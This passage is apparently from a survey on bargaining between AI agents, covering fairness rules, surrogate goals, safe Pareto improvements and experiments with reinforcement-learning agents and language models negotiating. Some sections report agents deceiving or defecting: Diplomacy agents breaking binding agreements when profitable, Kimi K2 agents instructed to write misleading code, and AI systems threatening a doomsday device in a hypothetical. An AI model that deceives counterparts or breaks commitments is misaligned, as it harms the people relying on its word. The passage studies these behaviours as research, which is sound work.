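Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a middle course, which is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less from it than it would from a fair one. Suppose you think 12 points each is fair, but the other party honestly believes it should get 13 and you 11. If you fail to agree, you each get 8. Accepting the other party's terms would give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. You can avoid this by accepting 10 for yourself and 11 for the other party. Both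 of you still do better than 8, but the other party gets one point less than it would have from the split you consider fair.

A party that can't change an unfair offer can still make it unprofitable for the other side by accepting at random. Suppose that a fair split of 100 units is 50 each, that both sides get nothing without a deal, and that A offers B 30 and keeps 70. If B accepts with probability 5/7, A averages 70 × 5/7 = 50 units, the same as from a fair offer. B should therefore accept slightly less often, so that A gets slightly less than it would from a fair offer. B still averages about 21 units, compared with nothing if it always refused.

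The worse the offer, the less often B accepts. If A offers only 10 units, B accepts slightly less than 5 times in 9. The calculation must also include what A gets without a deal. If each side has 20 units to fall back on, B accepts an offer of 30 slightly less than 3 times in 5, because accepting exactly 3 times in 5 would give A an average of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50.

The rule works well when one side uses Nash's solution and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If A insists on 66.7 units and B considers 61.8 fair, B can accept almost 93 percent of the time, so their small disagreement prevents a deal about one time in fourteen instead of every time.

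A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each party the share that the other considers fair for it. A would get 61.8 units and B 33.3, so they would waste only 4.9. Neither could get more by exaggerating its own claim, because that claim affects only the other's share. But a party would also lose nothing by exaggerating, so it could threaten to do it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a party that exaggerates ends up with less.

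In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that such rules would fully solve the problem only if nearly everyone used them, or if the other side chose its demand in response to the rule. A might instead have expected B to give in and locked in a demand for 70 before learning how B would respond. When A discovers its mistake, it can't change the demand. If each side has 20 units to fall back on, the deal fails at least 2 times in 5.

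Such mistakes do more damage in Chicken. If 3 is the fair payoff and A has thrown away its steering wheel, B should swerve slightly less than 6 times in 7. A then averages just below 3, so it would have done better not to commit. But the drivers crash about one time in seven, and B averages −0.4, compared with 1 if it always swerved. The rule deters a driver who predicts it correctly, but one who doesn't may still commit, which leaves both worse off.

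### Surrogate goals

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer published a formal theory of such changes in 2022. The aim is for A and B to make the same demands as before but suffer less damage when those demands clash.

*Surrogate goals* are the oldest example. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post a year later.

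*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat by Alice to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 and his AI agent refuses such demands 40 percent of the time, the threat costs Bob an average of $400 in damage and Alice an average of $40 in advertising.

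Bob now gives the agent an additional goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still gives in 60 percent of the time and Alice still spends $40 on average, but Bob no longer suffers the $400 in damage.

So far Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat. Bob could give her one by making the agent yield just as readily to a threat to burn $95, which would save Alice $5 whenever the threat failed. The arrangement also requires Alice to believe the agent has the new goal. If she suspects it will ignore threats to burn money, the advertisements remain the better threat.

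Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal and tested them in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They compared several methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Further training taught a model to respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. In one version, the researchers also trained the model to translate.

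The three-step procedure keeps the surrogate goal out of the final prompt, which matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless to its user may be less willing to give in. The procedure worked about as well as further training, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. These results show that the behaviour is possible in simple cases, where the model can only give in or refuse. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

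### Replacing the fight with a lottery

A and B can use the same idea when each threatens to fight. They bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the fight and honour the result. In the simplest case, the simulation is a lottery with the same odds as the real fight.

In the earlier game where only B knew its cost of fighting, each side had an even chance of winning a fight. A demanded 55 units, and B fought a quarter of the time. On average, A got 51.25 units and B got 45.6.

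If an even lottery replaced the fight, B could expect 50 units by refusing, so it would normally reject the 45 that A leaves it. To keep the bargaining as it was, A and B must each give their own agent a surrogate goal that makes it treat the lottery as being as bad as the real fight. A's agent still demands 55, and B's agent still refuses a quarter of the time, but the refusals no longer destroy anything. A's average rises to 53.75 and B's to 46.25.

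This works even if the parties can't agree on what a fair division would be. They could replace every fight with an equal division only if both preferred that to what they expected to get otherwise, and a party that expects its rival to give in would refuse. In Chicken, for example, letting a fair coin decide who swerves would be worth 3 to each driver. But if each driver is 90 percent sure that the other will swerve, each expects 3.6 from daring and rejects the coin toss.

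Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how such drivers could still accept a safe Pareto improvement. They give B a third option, conceding, which is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. B would never concede in the ordinary game, because swerving is always better for it. Before the real game, A and B each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have bound themselves to actions and payments that turn what they write into these payoffs:

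| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| A writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A gives B 3 of its payoff of 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that both really dare and 7 in 12 that both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average, instead of −9.

Every payoff in the new table is half the original payoff plus 2.5, and no outcome is worse for either driver. Writing "dare" is still the better choice only if the other driver is more than five-sixths likely to write "swerve", so A and B should choose as before. Two drivers who are each 90 percent sure that the other will give way now expect 4.3 instead of 3.6, so both accept the new table. Both will then write "dare" and turn out to be wrong, but they will lose much less than they would have under the original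 table.

Some games allow no such improvement if the parties can only choose actions. Payments between them make improvements possible in more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if A and B can also sell an outsider a contract that pays out according to what they write, an improvement exists in almost every game where the total payoff can vary.

### When a party would refuse

A change that would benefit both parties if they bargained as before may leave one worse off by making the other bargain harder. Suppose that A's agent knows the lottery will replace the fight but lacks the surrogate goal. Failure is now worth 50 units to A instead of 40, so A's best demand rises from 55 to 60. If B's agent still responds as though the fight were real, it refuses half the time. A's average payoff rises to 55, but B's falls to 45, below the 45.6 it got when the fights were real. B should therefore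 refuse the lottery unless A can prove that its demand will stay at 55.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two forms this proof could take. *Participation independence* means that A demands what it would have demanded if B had refused to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* means that A demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B would refuse. Suppose A expects B to join and demands 60 percent. It would still demand 60 if B unexpectedly stayed out, but it would have demanded only 50 if it had known in advance that B would stay out. A meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers don't yet know whether meeting the first is enough to persuade B.

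Either condition requires B to check what A would have done in circumstances that never arose. This may be harder than checking what A's program will do now, because A's expectations could have influenced many earlier decisions, including how it trained its agents. The agenda asks whether a surrogate goal could avoid this difficulty. If A first adopts the goal and then leaves all its bargaining to an agent with that goal, B might only need to verify the goal.

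A and B may also want different improvements. If each believes it would win 65 percent of fights, each expects 55 units from fighting and will reject an even lottery worth 50. An accurate simulation would attract both, since each would expect 65 from it, but they would still have to bargain over how to build it, because each could insist on a version that favours its own side.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses these problems with *renegotiation programs*. Such a program makes its usual demand and, if the demands clash, proposes a less destructive outcome. If both sides propose the same outcome, they accept it. If the other side doesn't use a renegotiation program, the program keeps to its original plan.

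The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both still make these demands and fail to agree, but they then struggle for control without using the device. Both prefer this to the original outcome.

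Each program can offer a set of fallbacks to avoid a dispute over which one to use. The set includes only those that leave the other side no better off than if it had given in completely, so the other side gains nothing by provoking a clash. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each has its own incentive to use such a program. Macé and colleagues (2024) summarise the guarantee in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*: no party gets less than it would from the peaceful deal it likes least.

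This guarantee is weak when the parties are dividing something valuable but strong when a war would be catastrophic. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, with nothing to fall back on, and a war would leave each at −50. The worst peaceful deal gives a party nothing, so each is sure of at least 0. The programs prevent the loss of 50 on each side, but both parties could still get nothing, wasting all 100 units.

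### What the 2026 agenda leaves open

The proof assumes that A and B commit independently, but in a commitment race, one of them may announce its program early to influence the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds, but it has not yet checked this precisely.

The assumptions about beliefs are also open to dispute. A needs to believe that B won't bargain harder just because A is willing to renegotiate. This seems reasonable if harder bargaining would disqualify B from the fallback. But B might stay out of the arrangement and demand more from anyone known to use renegotiation programs, because it expects them to concede more. The agenda also identifies a flaw in one of the published programs, which offers a fallback without requiring the other side to keep its demands unchanged. The fix looks simple, but the Center hasn't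 confirmed it yet.

A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal doesn't want threats against that goal to be carried out, so it has a reason not to inflate its demands. If it sets its demands before adopting the goal, those threats give it no reason to moderate them. A developer could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, it might forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for that case.

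Some critics ask why sufficiently advanced AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that they probably would, but worries that earlier systems, or the people in charge of them, may make crude commitments that prevent their successors from using safe Pareto improvements. It therefore plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial tests and a staff shortage that is holding back the work.

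## Experiments: agents trained to bargain

When theory allows many divisions between equals, agents that learn together can settle on one because they adapt to each other until they follow the same convention. Experiments with such agents can therefore show which conventions learning produces. To find out how systems that learned separately would treat each other, researchers also have to pair agents from different training runs, which is called *cross-play*. Even then, the agents usually come from one laboratory and one training method, so they are probably more alike than systems from rival developers.

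### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, used cross-play to study clashes between fairness norms. They trained simple agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which agents try actions and become more likely to repeat those that bring more reward. Both agents in a pair had the same design, so neither was generally more capable.

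One game was a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky. Meeting at the Bach concert was worth 4 to player A and 1 to player B, meeting at the Stravinsky concert was worth 2 to each, and failing to meet was worth nothing. Some agents had no built-in standard of fairness. Pairs of these agents that trained together learned to meet, but different pairs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different pairs failed to coordinate when they played each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs cooperated.

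In a more complex game, two agents moved around a grid and collected coins. They could collect a shared coin only by stepping on it together, and it was worth more to one of them. Each could also collect private coins of its own colour. Taking only shared coins gave the highest total reward, but for a more equal result, the favoured agent had to let the other take a private coin occasionally. The researchers trained some agents to maximise the total and others to limit inequality. Both kinds punished behaviour they classed as cheating. A third kind could follow either standard, and switched when it detected that its partner was using a different one.

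In the table, a score of 0 means that cooperation failed completely, and a score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

| | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent: less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent: flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

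When the agents held different standards, they scored 0.12 in one case and 0.92 in the other, probably because they clash only when each prefers the standard that favours itself. If the less favoured agent wants equality, it takes extra coins, and a partner that cares only about the total punishes this as cheating. If the two swap standards, the less favoured agent cares only about the total and does not take extra coins.

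Making either agent flexible prevented most of the damage, but a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid one's standard. A developer who expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to build a rigid agent. Stastny and colleagues argue formally that, beyond a certain point, an agent can cooperate with more kinds of partner only by becoming exploitable.

The researchers chose the two standards in the coin game, so the scores measure how much agents lose when their standards clash, not how often training would produce a clash. Each agent also had exact information about the other's preferences. Agents didn't always learn the standard chosen for them. In Bach or Stravinsky, some agents trained to maximise the total learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs.

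### Breaking agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and can gain by coordinating their moves. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind took agents that already played well without communicating and let them make agreements. The agents all used the same trained networks to choose their moves, so they were equally skilled at that part of the game.

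In one version, two agents could agree on their exact moves for the next turn. An agent simulated that turn under many possible deals and ranked the deals by Nash's solution, using each side's chance of winning as its utility. The disagreement point reflected what each side could get by dealing with another player instead. These agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. In a simpler version, where agents could only agree not to attack each other, they won up to 1.56 times as often.

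These agreements were binding. When the researchers let agents break them, agents that did so whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as those that always kept their word. The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused all further deals with a player that had cheated them. Others punished the cheat by giving as much weight to lowering its chance of winning as to raising their own. Punishment worked better, and when most players used it, the cheats won less often than the punishers.

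The researchers then tuned a cheating agent to pick the best moment to break an agreement when playing against six punishers. It kept more than 99 percent of its agreements and won only 1.0 to 1.7 percent more often than its opponents. In the version with peace agreements, when it did cheat, it waited until about turn 82 in games that lasted 101 turns on average. It cheated when it had a lot to gain and the others had little strength left to retaliate.

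Fear of punishment can therefore partly replace enforceable promises between equals, but only while the victim is still strong enough to punish, unlike the loser of Fearon's gunfight. Punishing reduced the punisher's own reward, so agents that kept learning might have stopped doing it. The negotiators also all judged deals in the same way, so they didn't have the disagreements about fairness that Stastny and colleagues studied.

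### A test market for language models

Language models bargain in words, which makes the results harder to measure because a price mentioned in conversation might be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the economist Dirk Bergemann and colleagues solved this by separating offers from messages. The models could write anything to each other, but only a price submitted through a special command was binding, and only a formal acceptance closed the deal.

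The seller knew the lowest price it could accept, and the buyer knew the highest price it could pay. The seller named a price first, and the two had ten rounds to agree. In the tournament between five leading models of 2025, each pairing negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. For 200 of these products, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal.

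As in Liang and Xu's experiments, the split between two copies of the same model depended on the model. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 divided the surplus almost equally, with the seller getting 51.5 percent. With two copies of OpenAI's o3, the seller got 67.7 percent.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions. This approach brought it an average of 77.0 percent of the surplus across all opponents, and it also completed the most deals. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but got the smallest share of any buyer, 24.3 percent, and completed the fewest deals, so conceding quickly didn't make agreement more likely. The researchers advised all the models to open ambitiously, so the models' behaviour partly reflects that advice.

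Some of what o3 achieved depended on weaker opponents. When no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5 percent of the time. Copies of o3 never made this mistake with each other. A bargaining style that exploits errors may therefore gain much less against an equal.

### Training smaller models to haggle

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training had two stages:

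1. Copies of another model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiated with each other, and the Qwen models learned to imitate them.
2. The Qwen models then negotiated with GPT-4.1. They made eight attempts at each negotiation, and reinforcement learning made the choices in the better attempts more likely. An attempt could earn up to 1 point for the share of the surplus and up to 1.5 points for using the commands correctly and making consistent offers.

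The two stages worked against each other. Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. When selling to GPT-4.1, the smaller model raised its share of the surplus from 32.5 to 60.6 percent. The larger model became so demanding that it completed only 49.3 percent of the worthwhile deals, down from 97.3 percent. It got at most about 68 percent of the surplus in completed deals in any price range. Counting failed deals as zero, that is no more than 34 percent of the available surplus, compared with 38 percent before training.

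Reinforcement learning then taught the models to close deals. The larger seller's completion rate rose to 99.0 percent, but its share in those deals was 40.2 percent, barely above its original 39.4 percent. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, which gave a model no points for the surplus whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. Since walking away could never earn these points, the models learned to avoid it. In negotiations with o3-mini where no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller seller originally accepted a loss 4 percent of the time. Imitation cut this to 0.25 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5 percent.

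Imitation also improved how the models bargained over cheap items. On the cheapest fifth of items, the smaller buyer's share of the surplus against o3-mini rose from 1.8 percent to 31.5 percent, close to its share on expensive items. The buyer had never trained against o3-mini, so what it learned wasn't specific to one opponent. Reinforcement learning undid this improvement too.

The researchers did not pair the trained models with each other. Two equally capable models that had both learned to hold out might fail to agree even more often than the larger seller and GPT-4.1 did.

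Other studies had more success with reinforcement learning. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters earned nearly twice the reward of the best untrained model. The two models completed deals at similar rates, so most of the gain probably came from better terms.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. The scoring penalized failure to agree. They tested the sellers against two leading models that were not used in training. The best 12-billion-parameter version scored 0.601, on a scale where 1 is the seller's ideal contract. In the same role, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.504. The untrained 12-billion-parameter model had already scored 0.525, so training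 accounts for most but not all of this lead.

Training also changed how the larger sellers opened. Before training, the models proposed specific terms in their first message in at most 26 percent of negotiations. After training at the higher of two learning rates, the largest model did so in 99.7 percent. Its opening terms would have given it a score of 0.757 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, and it then conceded about 0.135. o3 similarly opened high and conceded later, but Tabacof and Joglekar could not tell whether the openings caused the better results. If two equally capable agents both learned to open this way, they would start further apart, and the advantage might disappear.

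Another of their results shows the danger of testing agents only on familiar partners, because a good average score can hide skills that work on only one kind of partner. One small seller, which learned from GPT models, improved mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra, the test buyer from the same family. It scored 0.175 higher against that buyer than against Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap for other versions of the same seller was at most 0.079. The experiment had only one buyer from each family, so it can't show that family resemblance was the cause.

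### Language models that read each other's programs

None of these agents could inspect the other side's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can make use of such access, which program equilibrium requires. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Predicting how a program responds to a partner that always cooperates is easier than predicting its response to a partner whose own cooperation is conditional, as FairBot has to do.

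In the main experiment, two agents based on the same model, Kimi K2, wrote programs to play for them. Each program received the other's code as input. After every ten-round game, each agent could study its opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten games per run.

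All three types generally earned the most with cooperative partners. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, even though they were the only ones that regularly wrote code to mislead. The programs read each other's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly turned into versions of tit for tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition rather than from readable code. The experiment provides less evidence about a single game, where reading the code would matter most.

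Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. Both games have only one obvious way to cooperate, so the agents never had to settle on one of several fair divisions, which the separately trained agents failed to do in Bach or Stravinsky.

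## Experiments: language models measured against theoretical benchmarks

General-purpose language models can bargain with only a prompt and no special training. Researchers judge how well they bargain by comparing their results with a benchmark, such as a computed equilibrium or the largest surplus the parties could have shared.

### A supply contract with a known solution

Liang and Xu used a game whose equilibrium they could compute. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. Unsold units are worthless, so the best order equals the average demand. If demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, that order creates an expected surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. If the parties don't agree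 within ten rounds, both get nothing.

A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller would then accept a smaller payment. A buyer with low demand can prove it by ordering so little that a buyer with high demand would lose too many sales by ordering the same amount.

The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which extends subgame-perfect equilibrium to games with private information by also requiring each party to update its beliefs from the other's offers. In this game, a buyer that moves first reveals its demand through its opening offer, and the seller accepts immediately. A seller that moves first makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand accepts. A buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. The experiment's negotiations were split evenly by who moved first and by whether demand was high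 or low, so players following the equilibrium would have needed 1.25 rounds on average.

Except for the buyer's demand, the prompts gave both agents all the information, including both discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 per round. The prompts did not explain how to play.

### Nearly every deal, but slowly

In 2,160 of the 9,840 negotiations, the same model played both sides under these rules. The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and Liang and Xu found that they kept only 66.2 percent of the surplus after the cost of delay, compared with 96.4 percent in the equilibrium.

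The delay probably matters less outside the experiment, because two language models can exchange offers in seconds and no company loses a tenth of its profit in that time. Liang and Xu treat the lower figure as a stress test. When they removed the cost of delay from the prompts, the agents captured about as much surplus as before but took 4.02 rounds, compared with 3.39 for equally patient agents under the original prompts.

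The delay was partly due to sellers' opening offers. Sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between 40 and 80. That order is too small for buyers with high demand and too large for buyers with low demand, so the parties had to correct it later. Buyers that moved first asked for roughly the right amounts, 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Some buyers with high demand pretended that it was low, as the theory predicts. But they did this least often when they were impatient, which is when they have the most reason to do it in equilibrium.

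The best model from each company captured 98.9 percent of the surplus before losses from delay, and the weakest models captured 91.0 percent. But the best models took more rounds, 3.25 against 2.75. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions not to, while the best models never did this in self-play.

The agents lost only 1.1 percent of the possible surplus by failing to agree, much less than they lost through badly chosen contract terms. This is encouraging, but the game left out most of the conditions that make failure likely in theory. The agents could not bind themselves to a demand, and neither had an alternative to a deal.

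### Patience and the division of the surplus

Patience moved the split in the direction that theory predicts, but not as far. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13 percent of the surplus, but buyers played by the models got 40.2 percent. When the buyer was the more patient side, its equilibrium share was about 91 percent, but it got 70.9 percent. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium predicts.

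Liang and Xu measured how far the buyer's share depended on the announced patience, the level of demand, who moved first, and the model's capability tier. Together, these four factors explained 15.4 percent of the variation in the split. Patience alone explained 13.8 percent, so the 90 percent that Liang and Xu attribute to patience is a share of the explained variation, not of all the variation. The calculation left out which company had made the model, so it doesn't show that patience matters nine times as much as the choice of model.

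A firm that suffers from delay can still prompt its agent to bargain patiently. Liang and Xu tested this by varying the discount factor in one side's prompt while keeping the other side's at 0.9. When the firm's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers when prompted with 0.9. Buyers were less predictable, and when the real factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers if prompted to be less patient than the firm really was, contrary to Rubinstein's model. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the gains they report are probably too high.

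If both principals made their agents as patient as possible, neither would gain an advantage, and the split would depend more on the models' own habits. The agents also had no reason to doubt each other's patience, because their prompts stated it as a fact, but a real opponent might not believe it. Other instructions may matter less. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

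### Equals from different companies

The buyer's share in self-play, averaged over each company's models, ranged from 40 percent for OpenAI's models to 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Among the Qwen models, it ranged from 53 percent for the oldest to 91 percent for Qwen3-Max. When two equally capable copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer got more than ten times as much as the seller. The buyer had private information, but so did the buyers that used OpenAI's models, and they got less than half on average.

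Liang and Xu also had the three companies' best models negotiate with each other 1,440 times. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in percent and includes the results from self-play.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

Swapping roles mattered most between Qwen and Gemini, where the gap was about 18 points. That is as large as the gap Liang and Xu found between GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini. In that pairing, the buyer got 52.3 percent when GPT-5.2 was buying and 35.2 percent when GPT-5-mini was.

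Qwen was the most successful buyer against each of the three sellers and the least successful seller against each of the three buyers. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in the mixed pairings, where it averaged 66.7 percent as a buyer, but Gemini had the advantage of buying from Qwen, the most generous seller, which Qwen itself faced only in self-play. GPT-5.2 was the least successful buyer against every seller, and as a seller it was the best or within half a point of the best.

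Qwen shifted deals towards the buyer whichever side it was on, and GPT-5.2 shifted them towards the seller. This looks more like a difference in conventions about what buyers and sellers should get than a difference in toughness, since a tougher model would have done well in both roles. Liang and Xu could not tell where the difference came from. Possible sources include training data and the behaviour that companies reward in training. The differences between companies remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't fully explain them.

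In theory, different conventions can lead to incompatible demands. In self-play, Qwen's buyer got 91 percent and GPT-5.2's seller got 62 percent. If each had insisted on that share when facing the other, no deal would have been possible. But all 1,440 negotiations between different companies' models ended in agreement, and when Qwen bought from GPT-5.2, it settled for 59 percent on average. Apparently, agents find a compromise when they can revise their demands and get nothing without a deal. Systems that had locked in their demands before meeting would not be able to adjust in this way.

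A principal can infer little about how a model will perform against others from its results against itself. GPT-5.2 got 37.9 percent when buying from itself and 66.4 percent when buying from Qwen. The figures may also soon be out of date, since Liang and Xu expect the shares and rankings to change as companies update their models.

### Extreme prices and generous trades

Language models did worse in earlier experiments. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, each against a copy of itself in 100 negotiations. The seller could accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. People who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study typically settled on $230,000. With all four models, the buyer's offers centred on $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. Two of the models typically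 settled at that price, and the other two at $226,300 and $228,500.

Shah and colleagues concluded that language models anchor at extremes, regardless of how strong their position is. In further tests, they varied how urgently each side needed a deal and what alternatives it had. Given details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled on $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was in a strong position. GPT-4o-mini settled on $225,000 in all six scenarios.

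A simpler explanation for the buyers' anchor may be that they were following instructions. The buyer prompts that the paper prints, which come from these further tests, name $225,000 as the target price. This doesn't explain why the sellers gave way so easily from an asking price of $240,000. The four models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, were all small for their time, so they are a weak basis for the paper's claim that better models don't negotiate better. The newer models that Liang and Xu tested did respond to their bargaining position, at least when it depended on patience.

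*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 216 people in a trading game. Groups of three exchanged coloured chips, and each player started with ten of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. For the other colours, each player had their own private values, between 10 cents and $1. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents, both can gain when the first gives the second blue chips in exchange for green ones. Each person played two games and kept their earnings from one of them.

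Groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents then played from the same starting positions, and so did groups of *Bayesian agents*, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible set of valuations and rules out those that contradict what the other players accept or refuse. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected profit.

The benchmark was the largest total gain that a planner who knew everyone's valuations could have arranged without making anyone worse off. Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent of it, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o both achieved between 54 and 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent.

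GPT-4o and the people reached similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have cost them money. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

Each group contained only one kind of player, which limits what these results show about mixed markets. GPT-4o's generosity benefited other copies of GPT-4o, but a demanding opponent might have exploited it. The Bayesian agents assumed that others would accept any profitable trade, which was true within their own group but might not be true of people who care about fairness. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose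 valid trades.

### What newer models do with full information

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each model dealt with copies of itself in three settings, and the study varied how much the copies knew about each other.

In one setting, two agents bargained over the price of a single good. With *coarse* information, they knew only whether a profitable deal existed. With *full* information, they knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that started also made the last offer. Delay didn't reduce the value of a deal, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the starter gets almost everything, however many messages there are. The other agent can refuse until the end, but it must then choose between a tiny share and nothing.

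With full information and room for only one offer, several models came close to the equilibrium, in which one side gets nearly everything. Erdogan and colleagues scored agreements from 0, when one side gets everything, to 1 for an even split. GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.06, which corresponds to a split of about 98 to 2. People playing this game, known as the ultimatum game, usually offer much more. With six messages, the equilibrium was the same, but GPT-6 Sol's average rose to 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.92, equivalent to a split of 64 to 36. Grok 4.7 stayed at 0.17. Its sellers got 98.7 percent of the surplus when they started and 17.4 percent when the buyer did.

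Newer models therefore don't generally go to extremes, and one that does may be closer to the theory than the models that split evenly. When failed deals count as 0, full information raised the six-message score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

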